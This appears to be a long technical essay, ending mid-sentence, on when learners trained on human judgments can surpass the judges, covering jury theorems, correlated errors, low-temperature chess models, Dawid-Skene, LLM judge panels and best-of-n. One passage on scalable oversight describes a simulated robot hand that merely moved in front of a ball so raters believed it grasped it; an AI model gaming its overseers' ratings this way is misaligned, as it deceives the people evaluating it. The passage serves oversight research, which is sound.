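If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. Voting makes things worse if the judges are more often wrong than right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25% of the time.

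A secret ballot stops judges from influencing each other, but their errors still aren't independent if they all heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on most cases, but only 25% of the time on the one case in ten where the evidence is misleading. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right on nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 90% as the group grows.

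Treating the misleading cases as a separate group makes the judges' errors independent within that group, but the premise about competence then fails because the judges are wrong there more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between the two premises. It rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible and considers it much more plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

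When a question has many possible answers, judges who are each right only 40% of the time can still give the correct answer more votes than any other, provided their mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. This matters for language models, which usually choose among many possible answers.

### Averages of numerical judgments

For scores and estimates, the corresponding result concerns the variance of an average. Dawes gives the ingredient in a footnote: if $M$ variables each have a variance of one and an average correlation of $\bar r$, their sum has a variance of $M+M(M-1)\bar r$. Apply this to the errors of $n$ judges, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and with an average correlation of $\rho$ between two judges' errors. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so

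$$\text{variance of the average error}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. In the grant example, a reviewer's error has a variance of 250, of which 25 is shared, so $\rho$ is 0.1 and ten reviewers typically miss by about 6.9 points, as before. The variance of the panel's average error stays above 25 however many reviewers it has, and ten reviewers with independent errors would reach 25, since 250/10 is 25. Even with a correlation of 0.1, then, an infinite panel is no more accurate than ten independent reviewers.

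In the best-known demonstration of averaging, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, some 800 people at a county fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was within 1% of the true weight. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested whether such successes are typical. They put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to about 1,700 people online and collected more than 500,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others.

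On a single question, the crowd was only moderately better than its members, ranking at the 66th percentile of individuals on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. Over all 20 questions in a subject, it ranked at about the 86th percentile, because people who did very well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd rarely did badly. In subjects where some people were experts, such as the populations of countries, those people consistently did better than the crowd. Few people did so on the retail prices of products, where nobody seemed to know much more than anyone else.

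Simoiu and colleagues also let some participants see the crowd's current answer before giving their own. On multiple-choice subjects, this lowered the crowd's rank from the 87th percentile to the 80th. When the first few answers were poor, later participants followed them and the crowd didn't recover. This is a reason to collect training judgments from people who can't see each other's answers.

### Chess players and a low sampling temperature

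Nobody needs to take a vote or compute an average before training a language model. The model learns how often people give each answer, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how it uses those frequencies. If the model has learned the probability $p(y)$ for answer $y$, then at temperature $\tau$ it gives that answer with probability

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

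(This is the usual formula. Zhang and colleagues write theirs with exponentials of the probabilities, but at temperatures near zero both versions pick the most probable answer.)

Two chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and one particular mistake the other 60%, but their mistakes are different. A learner trained on equal numbers of their games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, in line with Proposition 1. At 0.5 it plays the best move 47% of the time, at 0.1 about 90%, and at 0.001 practically always.

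Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, but the vote counts every move in the data, not just each player's favourite. If each player in the example named only one move, the best move would get no votes, because both prefer their own mistake. Because every move counts, the method can also work with a single judge. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one expert answers correctly most of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random, a learner at low temperature is better than the expert. Goldberg hoped for the same kind of improvement from a model of one clinician.

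To test the idea, the researchers trained small language models (50 million parameters) on chess games from a Lichess database of about a billion games. The models read the games as text and were given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

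At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point lead should win roughly 95% of the points in a match, so by this measure the model trained on the weaker group was much stronger than every player it had learned from. This satisfies the strong sense of "better than the judges". The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its best players.

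Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at a low temperature by the model trained on the weakest players. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the model made and after moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

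Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players are more alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The 2000 player may be better because of moves that hardly any 1500 player considers, and a vote can't find those moves. Moves did vary less in the games of the group with the higher limit, in positions that occurred often enough to compare. But they would also vary less if stronger players simply agreed on good moves more often. And since none of the three models got much beyond 1500, they may have been too small to learn to play better without seeing the board. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

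A learner trained only on people's moves can play chess better than any of those people, contrary to the ceiling argument. One could accept this and still fairly object that it is only an ensemble effect, as with Galton's ox, and that talk of a model "transcending" its teachers makes it sound grander than it is. Zhang and colleagues largely agree about the mechanism, writing that their results show "just denoising of errors" and are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

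An ordinary vote is impossible for most positions between about the sixteenth move and the endgame, because each occurs only once in the data and has only one recorded move. The learner has to estimate what many players would do from what they did in similar positions. A learner trained on grant reviews would have to do the same, because two reviews of a proposal hardly provide an average. How well it removed individual errors would then depend on how well it recognised which proposals are alike.

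### Combining specialists

A learner can also gain when its judges know different things. Zhang and colleagues consider experts who each know one area and guess at random everywhere else. Suppose ten such people answer a question with four options and only one knows the answer. On average, the correct option gets 10% of the answers from the person who knows and a quarter of the remaining 90% by luck, 32.5% in all, while each wrong option gets 22.5%. The guesses don't favour any wrong option, so at low temperature the learner gives the correct answer, even though the answers aren't labelled by expertise.

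People often don't guess at random about subjects outside their field, though, and many may believe the same falsehood. The learner can still do well if the people who know a subject write more about it, as the lawyer and the doctor do in the earlier example. A learner that sampled from their answers was right 82% of the time. If each always gives the same answer to the same question, a learner at low temperature gives the lawyer's answers on law and the doctor's on medicine, and is right 90% of the time.

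Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a learner can do better than the people it imitates:

- *Skill denoising* cancels errors that different people make independently.
- *Skill selection* takes each answer from the people who know the subject, as with the lawyer and the doctor.
- *Skill generalization* combines what different people know in order to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

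They tested each on language models with a network of facts about invented people and places, so that the models' earlier training could not help. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. They then trained the models on the paragraphs and had them complete sentences about the facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80% of the time at low temperature, but only about as accurate as the experts at a temperature of 1. It could do so much better than the experts at low temperature because each false belief was a random wrong name or place, so the experts rarely made the same error. The number of experts also mattered, because each expert repeats the same false beliefs in every paragraph, and more text from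 the same few people doesn't cancel them.

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct beliefs about 1% or 10% of all the facts. They also varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the models were almost always right.

Whether the learner gets the right answer can depend on how closely people keep to their own area. Suppose ten of 100 people know a fact and always mention it when the topic comes up, and the other 90 share one false belief about it. If those 90 mention their belief a tenth of the time, the data contain about ten true statements for every nine false ones, and the learner gives the true answer. If they mention it a fifth of the time, there are 18 false statements for every ten true ones, and the learner repeats the falsehood. The experiment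 again used random substitutions to create false beliefs, so it was a mild test of how well selection works against misconceptions that many people share.

The test of skill generalization used questions that require two facts. For example, one expert might know who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, but no expert knows both. The training data contained 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts, so the model could learn the form of such questions. On questions that joined facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that guesses from how often names and relations occur together. Describing the single facts in more varied words raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

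Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the name of the novelist, raised its accuracy to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns the problem back into skill selection, since each of the two facts is known to at least one expert. Even without writing out that step, the models could complete nearly all the single facts correctly, so they mostly had the necessary knowledge but failed to combine it.

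## Errors that judges share

Reviewers of a grant proposal read the same document, and most of them trained in the same field and know which topics are in fashion. If the applicants exaggerated their preliminary results, all the reviewers may overrate the proposal, and averaging their scores won't correct the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such influences as common causes of people's judgments, and even a hot or noisy room can be one. Judges' errors then correlate, because one judge's mistake is a sign of a misleading influence that probably affected the others too.

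### Juries that see the same evidence

Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors can't see how it got there unless that person was present. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury would almost certainly acquit. Dietrich and List (2004) use this case to criticize the theorem in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' errors of interpretation are independent.

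As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading, as with the stray hair, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. In the earlier example, where the evidence is misleading in one case in ten, that chance is 90%.

Unanimity doesn't help much either. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence the jurors share is misleading in 10% of cases where the defendant is guilty and 10% where the defendant is innocent. However many jurors vote "guilty", the probability of guilt stays below 90%. A court that requires a probability above 95% could therefore never convict, even if all ten million jurors in Dietrich and List's example voted "guilty".

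Correlation doesn't always impose such a limit. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a very large crowd still reaches the right answer if the average covariance between its members' errors shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. This can happen when each person is influenced by only a few acquaintances. The grant reviewers in the earlier example don't meet this condition, because the covariance between any two reviewers' errors is 25 however many reviewers there are.

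### Nine language models and about two votes

Developers increasingly use panels of language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

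The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, which also follows from the formula for the variance of an average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

With the same correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. (Ten grant reviewers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 5.3.)

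On 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimated that only about 7% of the shortfall arose because some pairs are hard for everyone. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

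These figures measure agreement with people, so they can't show whether the models were ever right where most people were wrong. But they are a reason for caution when training a learner on the votes of several models, because nine matching labels may carry little more information than two.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

A learner should give more weight to the answers of better-informed judges. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They designed the method for patient records, but people now use it for many kinds of labels.

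Agreement is informative because accurate judges agree with each other often, while inaccurate ones agree less. Suppose radiologists A, B and C each say whether a scan shows a tumour, and their errors are independent. If A is right with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, whatever the truth, they agree with probability $p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. Writing $a$ for $2p-1$ simplifies this:

$$2\,P(\text{A and B agree})-1=a_A\,a_B$$

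If A agrees with B on 70% of scans and with C on 70%, while B and C agree on 60%, the three products are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying A's two products and dividing by the third gives $a_A^2=0.8$, so A is right 94.7% of the time. B and C are each right 72.4% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm reaches such estimates by repeated guessing, and it also works with more than two possible answers and with judges who make one kind of mistake more often than another. It alternates between estimating the judges' error rates from the likely answers and estimating the likely answers from the error rates. Here are 20 scans that fit the percentages above:

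| A | B | C | Number of scans | Probability of a tumour after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | 99.3% |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 64% |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 90% |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 90% |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 36% |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 10% |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 10% |
| no | no | no | 5 | 0.7% |

We first take the majority vote as the truth, so ten scans show a tumour and ten don't. A agrees with the majority on nine scans in each group, and B and C each agree on eight, so the estimated error rates are 10% for A and 20% each for B and C.

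The next step is to reconsider every scan using these rates. On the scan where only A said "no", the three answers have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if there is a tumour and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 if there isn't. Since tumours and clear scans are equally common, the probability of a tumour is 0.064/(0.064 + 0.036) = 64%, so the majority's answer is still the more likely one, but only narrowly.

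The next round estimates the error rates again, counting that scan as 64% of a tumour. In the fourth round, the scan's probability of showing a tumour falls below 50%, so A's answer outweighs B's and C's. The error rates eventually settle at the values found above, and A is right about 72% of the time when B and C both disagree with it.

The same data also fit judges who are usually wrong. If A were right 5.3% of the time and B and C 27.6%, they would agree exactly as often. The data can't rule this out, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are usually right.

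The method's other main assumption is visible in the probability that it assigns to the data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write as

$$P(y)=\prod_i\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose true answer is $k$, $y_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s answer on case $i$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives that answer when the truth is $k$. The formula multiplies the judges' probabilities, which is valid only if their answers are independent once the truth is fixed (*conditional independence*).

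Shared errors violate this assumption and can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose B and C learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. A is right 90% of the time and makes errors independently of B and C. B and C agree on every scan, and A agrees with each of them on 66%. The estimates that best fit these figures are 100% accuracy for B and C and only 66% for A. The method gives the most weight to the judges who agree best, so it counts the mistakes B and C share as correct answers.

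Shared errors also limited how much methods of combining votes could improve panels of language models. Across four datasets, established methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' performance and the performance expected if their errors were independent, even when Kohli let the methods use the correct answers.

Newer methods drop or weaken the assumption. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes CARE, which models the biases and correlations of language-model judges without using correct answers. Kohli reports that it reduced errors in combined scores by up to 25%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) keeps the panel's decision and estimates how far to trust it, also without correct answers. These methods still have to assume something about how a shared bias differs from real quality.

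### The surprisingly popular answer

Dawid and Skene's method needs many cases. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that works on a single question, if the judges also predict how other people will answer. It chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, explains it with a question most people get wrong, which is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

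When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people know only that it is a large, historic city in the state, so they answer "yes". A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% say "yes", but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. Suppose also that people know these two percentages but not which situation they are in.

Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 75% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and that 90% of people would say "yes" if it were and 60% if it were not. After consulting their own memories, those who lean towards "yes" use Bayes' rule to raise their estimate to 82%, and those who lean towards "no" lower theirs to 43%. The first group therefore expects 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 60%, or about 85%, of people to say "yes", and the second expects about 73%. The average prediction is 80%. Only 60% actually say "yes", so "no" is surprisingly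 popular, meaning more popular than predicted, and the method selects it.

People's predictions of the vote share for the correct answer can vary a good deal, but each is a weighted average of the true share and the smaller share that answer would get if it were wrong, so the average prediction is too low. This proof, which McCoy gives for questions with two answers, assumes a very large number of people who reason by Bayes' rule and know how common each answer would be whichever one is correct.

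Asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably reveal an error they share. In the researchers' survey, people who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania were about as confident as those who didn't. McCoy also proves that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce identical votes and confidence levels.

The researchers tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most average predictions were close to 50%. An answer that beats a prediction of 50% is the majority's answer, so the method could seldom improve on the vote in that category. It also beat majority voting on skin lesions, but Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the difference was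 not statistically significant.

In a test of the surprisingly popular rule, art professionals and students judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. Most erred towards low prices because they knew that expensive works are rare. On a $100,000 work, the average professional was right about 30% of the time and the professionals' majority only 10%. The rule corrected this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of people voted for it. But the researchers could count this as a success only because they knew the market prices. McCoy writes that the method also suits panel decisions about artistic merit and legal disputes, but the art test doesn't establish this, because it was about price.

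Prelec told Scientific American that the plan is to refine the method on questions with known answers and then "make the leap of faith" to questions without them. He argues that people reason in much the same way about both. His argument is plausible for a legal dispute about whether a signature is genuine, where a few people may know something that the others don't. It is less plausible for a dispute about what a vague statute means. If the statute means whatever most judges take it to mean, the popular answer is right by definition, and the surprisingly popular answer is wrong whenever it differs. The same problem arises for artistic merit if a work's merit is simply what people think of it.

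Even on factual questions, a minority's answer can be surprisingly popular because the minority is larger than people expected. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has announced that the world will end tomorrow. If 3% of people belong to it and everyone expects 1% to predict the end of the world, the rule selects the sect's answer. McCoy replies that extra information can be false, or that people may not know how common such beliefs are, which the proof assumes they do. Both points are fair, but a grant panel with an unexpectedly large clique of enthusiasts for a bad theory would still have the problem. And if every reviewer trusts the same exaggerated results, the method can't supply the missing information because nobody has it.

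Ordinary datasets for AI training record what people answered but not how they expected others to answer, so a developer who wanted to use the rule would have to collect those predictions as well.

### Paying judges without knowing the answer

Judges may also withhold what they know because they are careless or afraid of standing out. Paying them for correct answers requires an answer key, so economists have designed payments that depend only on the judges' reports.

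In *peer prediction*, a judge's report is turned into a forecast of what another judge will say, and the payment depends on how accurate the forecast is. Suppose past records show that when one radiologist sees a tumour, a second sees one 70% of the time, and that when the first doesn't, the second does 20% of the time. A report of "tumour" then counts as a 70% forecast, and "no tumour" as a 20% forecast. The payment in dollars is one minus the squared error of the forecast, which gives:

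| Report | Second radiologist says "tumour" | Second radiologist says "no tumour" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tumour" | $0.91 | $0.51 |
| "No tumour" | $0.36 | $0.96 |

A radiologist who sees a tumour expects a second radiologist to agree 70% of the time. An honest report therefore earns an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79, while a false report earns $0.54. A radiologist who sees no tumour earns an average of $0.84 by saying so and $0.59 by lying. Each radiologist therefore earns more on average by reporting honestly, provided the other does too.

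But if both always say "no tumour" without looking at the scans, each earns $0.96 every time, more than they could earn by being honest. They don't need to conspire if each expects the other to do the same. And if they are honest but have learned the same mistake, they are paid for repeating it.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, pays people for giving surprisingly common answers and for predicting others' answers well. If person $r$ gives answer $k$, the score is

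$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_l \bar x_l\ln\frac{y_{rl}}{\bar x_l}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_{rl}$ is person $r$'s own prediction for answer $l$, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The second term is highest when the person's predictions match the actual shares. This discourages people from making their favourite answer look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it, a kind of manipulation that McCoy worries about.

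In the Philadelphia example, 40% of people answer "no" and the geometric average of the predictions is about 19%, so the first term for "no" is ln(0.40/0.19), or about 0.7. For "yes" it is about −0.3. Someone who knows about Harrisburg therefore has a reason to answer "no", even though most people will disagree. If people were paid only for matching another person's answer, the same person would do better to answer "yes".

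In a large group whose members share the same background assumptions, an honest answer earns the highest expected score if everyone else is honest, but it may be false. In the sect example, each member's prophecy scores ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.1, while the answer from people outside the sect scores slightly below zero.

### Behaviour doesn't separate errors from values

All these methods assume something about how people's answers relate to the truth. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much a learner could work out about what a person wants without such an assumption. For example, a grant reviewer who gives high scores to fashionable proposals may be making a mistake, or may sincerely think that research should address what other scientists care about. The learner would have to tell which from the reviewer's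 behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's values by a reward function $R$, which measures how good each action is in each situation. A "planner" $p$ turns these values into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner covers all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. They give the learner the person's exact behaviour in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

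Any values at all are compatible with this behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores them and produces the behaviour anyway. Three explanations are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and is wrong every time.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Any explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three explanations above add almost nothing to that description, so they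 are among the simplest available. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account also adds almost nothing to its length. Dawid and Skene's data had a similar mirror-image explanation, in which the judges were nearly always wrong.

These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. A contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the three simple ones, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

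The theorem is about values, but a learner that sees only grant scores has much the same problem. As with the Austrian ratings, many combinations of merit and shared error fit the same scores, and the learner can't tell which is right by adding reviewers or preferring simple explanations.

People still judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would let a learner work out the rest. The result rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish how much a learner would have to assume.

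### Modelling what the judge believed

One such assumption is about what judges believed when they gave their ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, and people rewarded that too. A learner that treats the ratings as correct learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If it were also told that the raters believed they were seeing a grasp, it could infer that they value grasping and learn to grasp the ball instead.

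In Lang and Forré's theory, a judge thinks about behaviour in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. Let $R(\omega)$ be the value the judge places on feature $\omega$. If $\lambda(\omega)$ is how far the feature is really present and $\epsilon(\omega)$ is how far the judge believes it is, then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_\omega \lambda(\omega)R(\omega),\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_\omega \epsilon(\omega)R(\omega)$$

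The learner is given the ratings, the real features and the judge's beliefs about those features, and infers $R$ from them. If only grasping matters, and the judge gives a video 10 points in the mistaken belief that it shows a grasp, then a grasp is worth 10 points and the behaviour in the video is worth nothing.

Some ambiguity can remain. Suppose the judge also cares about whether the robot leaves the table undamaged, and believes every video shows both a grasp and an undamaged table. A rating of 10 could mean 7 points for the grasp and 3 for the table, or 2 and 8. The learner can't infer how the judge would rate a robot that grasps the ball but breaks the table. The judge's rating of one more video, in which the judge believes the robot did exactly that, would resolve the ambiguity.

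Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the combinations of features that the judge believed they saw. The judge's beliefs can be false, as long as they vary enough to make these sums possible.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré assume most of what the earlier theorem leaves unknown. Their judge may be badly mistaken about what happened, but always rates what they believe happened by the same values. The learner also has to know what the judge believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify this exactly, and they prove that a less exact model of the judge's beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large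 AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

For the grant reviewers, this kind of correction would require knowing which proposals contained exaggerated results and whether the reviewers had believed them, and the scores alone contain neither fact. With that information, the correction could lower the scores of those proposals without assuming that reviewers like exaggeration.

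## Recognising good work that one could not produce

A grant reviewer can often pick out the best proposal in a pile without being able to write one as good, so step 4 of the ceiling argument is doubtful. In preference learning, a learner can try many outputs that none of the judges would have written and keep the ones the judges like.

Judging can be easier than producing for several reasons. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes differences in memory from differences in computation. For memory, people find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it. For computation, a finished sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), creative work is even harder to produce because it has to be both good and new. The same paper points out that anyone who can test candidates can in principle produce a good one by testing them one after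 another. The obstacle is the time this search takes, which language models reduce by writing drafts quickly.

### The best of n drafts

Suppose a language model writes $n$ grant proposals and a judge keeps the one they rate best, a method known as best-of-$n$ sampling. As in the earlier example, the true merit of the drafts has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 points, and we assume it is normally distributed. Let $a_n$ be the average value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A perfect judge then picks a draft that is on average $\sigma a_n$ better than the model's average draft, or about 15 points better when there are 100 drafts.

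A real judge's score is the merit plus an error. If the errors are normal, average zero and have nothing to do with merit, a high score is partly luck. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the merit to expect behind it:

$$\text{expected merit}-\text{average merit}=(\text{score}-\text{average score})\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

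Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error. The highest of $n$ scores is on average $a_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$ above the average score. Multiplying this by the fraction gives the expected improvement in merit:

$$a_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}}=\rho\,\sigma\,a_n$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true merit. A single reviewer's correlation was 0.35, and that of an ideal learner trained on many reviewers' scores was 0.77.

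| Judge | Best of 10 drafts | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | +9.2 points | +15.0 | +19.4 |
| Ideal learner trained on reviewers' scores | +7.1 | +11.6 | +14.9 |
| Single reviewer | +3.3 | +5.3 | +6.9 |

A reviewer whose own proposals are typically 5 points better than the model's would do slightly better by picking one of 100 of the model's drafts than by writing a proposal, even though one reviewer's score is a poor guide to merit. A reward model that has learned the reviewers' average opinion would pick a draft more than 6 points better than the reviewer's own work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) checked the formula by simulation, with 20,000 trials at each setting. With 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the judge achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain.

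The top score greatly overstates how much better the top-scoring draft is. When one reviewer scores 100 drafts, the top score is on average 42 points above the mean, but the draft that gets it is only about 5 points better than the others.

The gain also grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $n$. Even a perfect judge would have to read about 3.5 million drafts, on average, to find one five standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-$n$ sampling is therefore little use for finding ideas the model rarely produces. Reinforcement learning can achieve larger gains because it changes the model, making good drafts more common so that training can build on them.

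### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration with language models. It used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries, then switched to preference learning, hiring people to compare pairs of summaries.

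The hired labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on choices, to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large but trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. So the learner surpassed the people it copied only when it was trained on choices. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, although its summaries were longer, which labellers tended to like. After a correction for length, they still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. They gave the top mark on a seven-point scale to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the posters'.

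Cunningham doubts this was a fair comparison. The labellers had explicit criteria, but as far as he can tell the posters had no incentive to meet them. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else, whereas a poster might only want to be funny or to get to the question quickly. Human reference summaries can also be easy to beat. On a collection of news articles, the labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary a person had written.

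The labellers also didn't write summaries themselves, so the study doesn't compare the model with its judges' own work. It does show that a learner can do better than the human examples it started from, at least by the labellers' standard. A preference in a side-by-side comparison is stronger evidence that one side is better if both were attempting the same task.

### Standards that people cannot state

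Cunningham attributes much of the gap between rating and producing to *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their judgments but cannot consciously access. He imagines someone who answers every question correctly on seeing it but has a mistaken theory of how the answers fit together. When asked which question has the highest answer, this person relies on the theory and gets it wrong. A learner trained on enough of the person's individual answers can search for the highest one. Similarly, a reviewer might say that good proposals are detailed but consistently give simple ones higher scores. A learner trained on the scores could write the kind of proposal the reviewer prefers.

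Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments were choices that people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, which papers won prizes, and how many readers voted for a story. From these the researchers built 42 prediction tasks and trained three kinds of model on each:

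- The *verifiable* model uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a change to some software makes failing tests pass.
- The *articulated* model also uses criteria written in words, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion for stories is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
- The *full* model is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with the scores on the criteria as additional input.

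Each model's accuracy is the chance that it ranks a text people chose above one they didn't, so a model that guesses scores 0.5. For readers' votes on stories from a Reddit writing forum, the articulated model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share of the predictable preference is therefore

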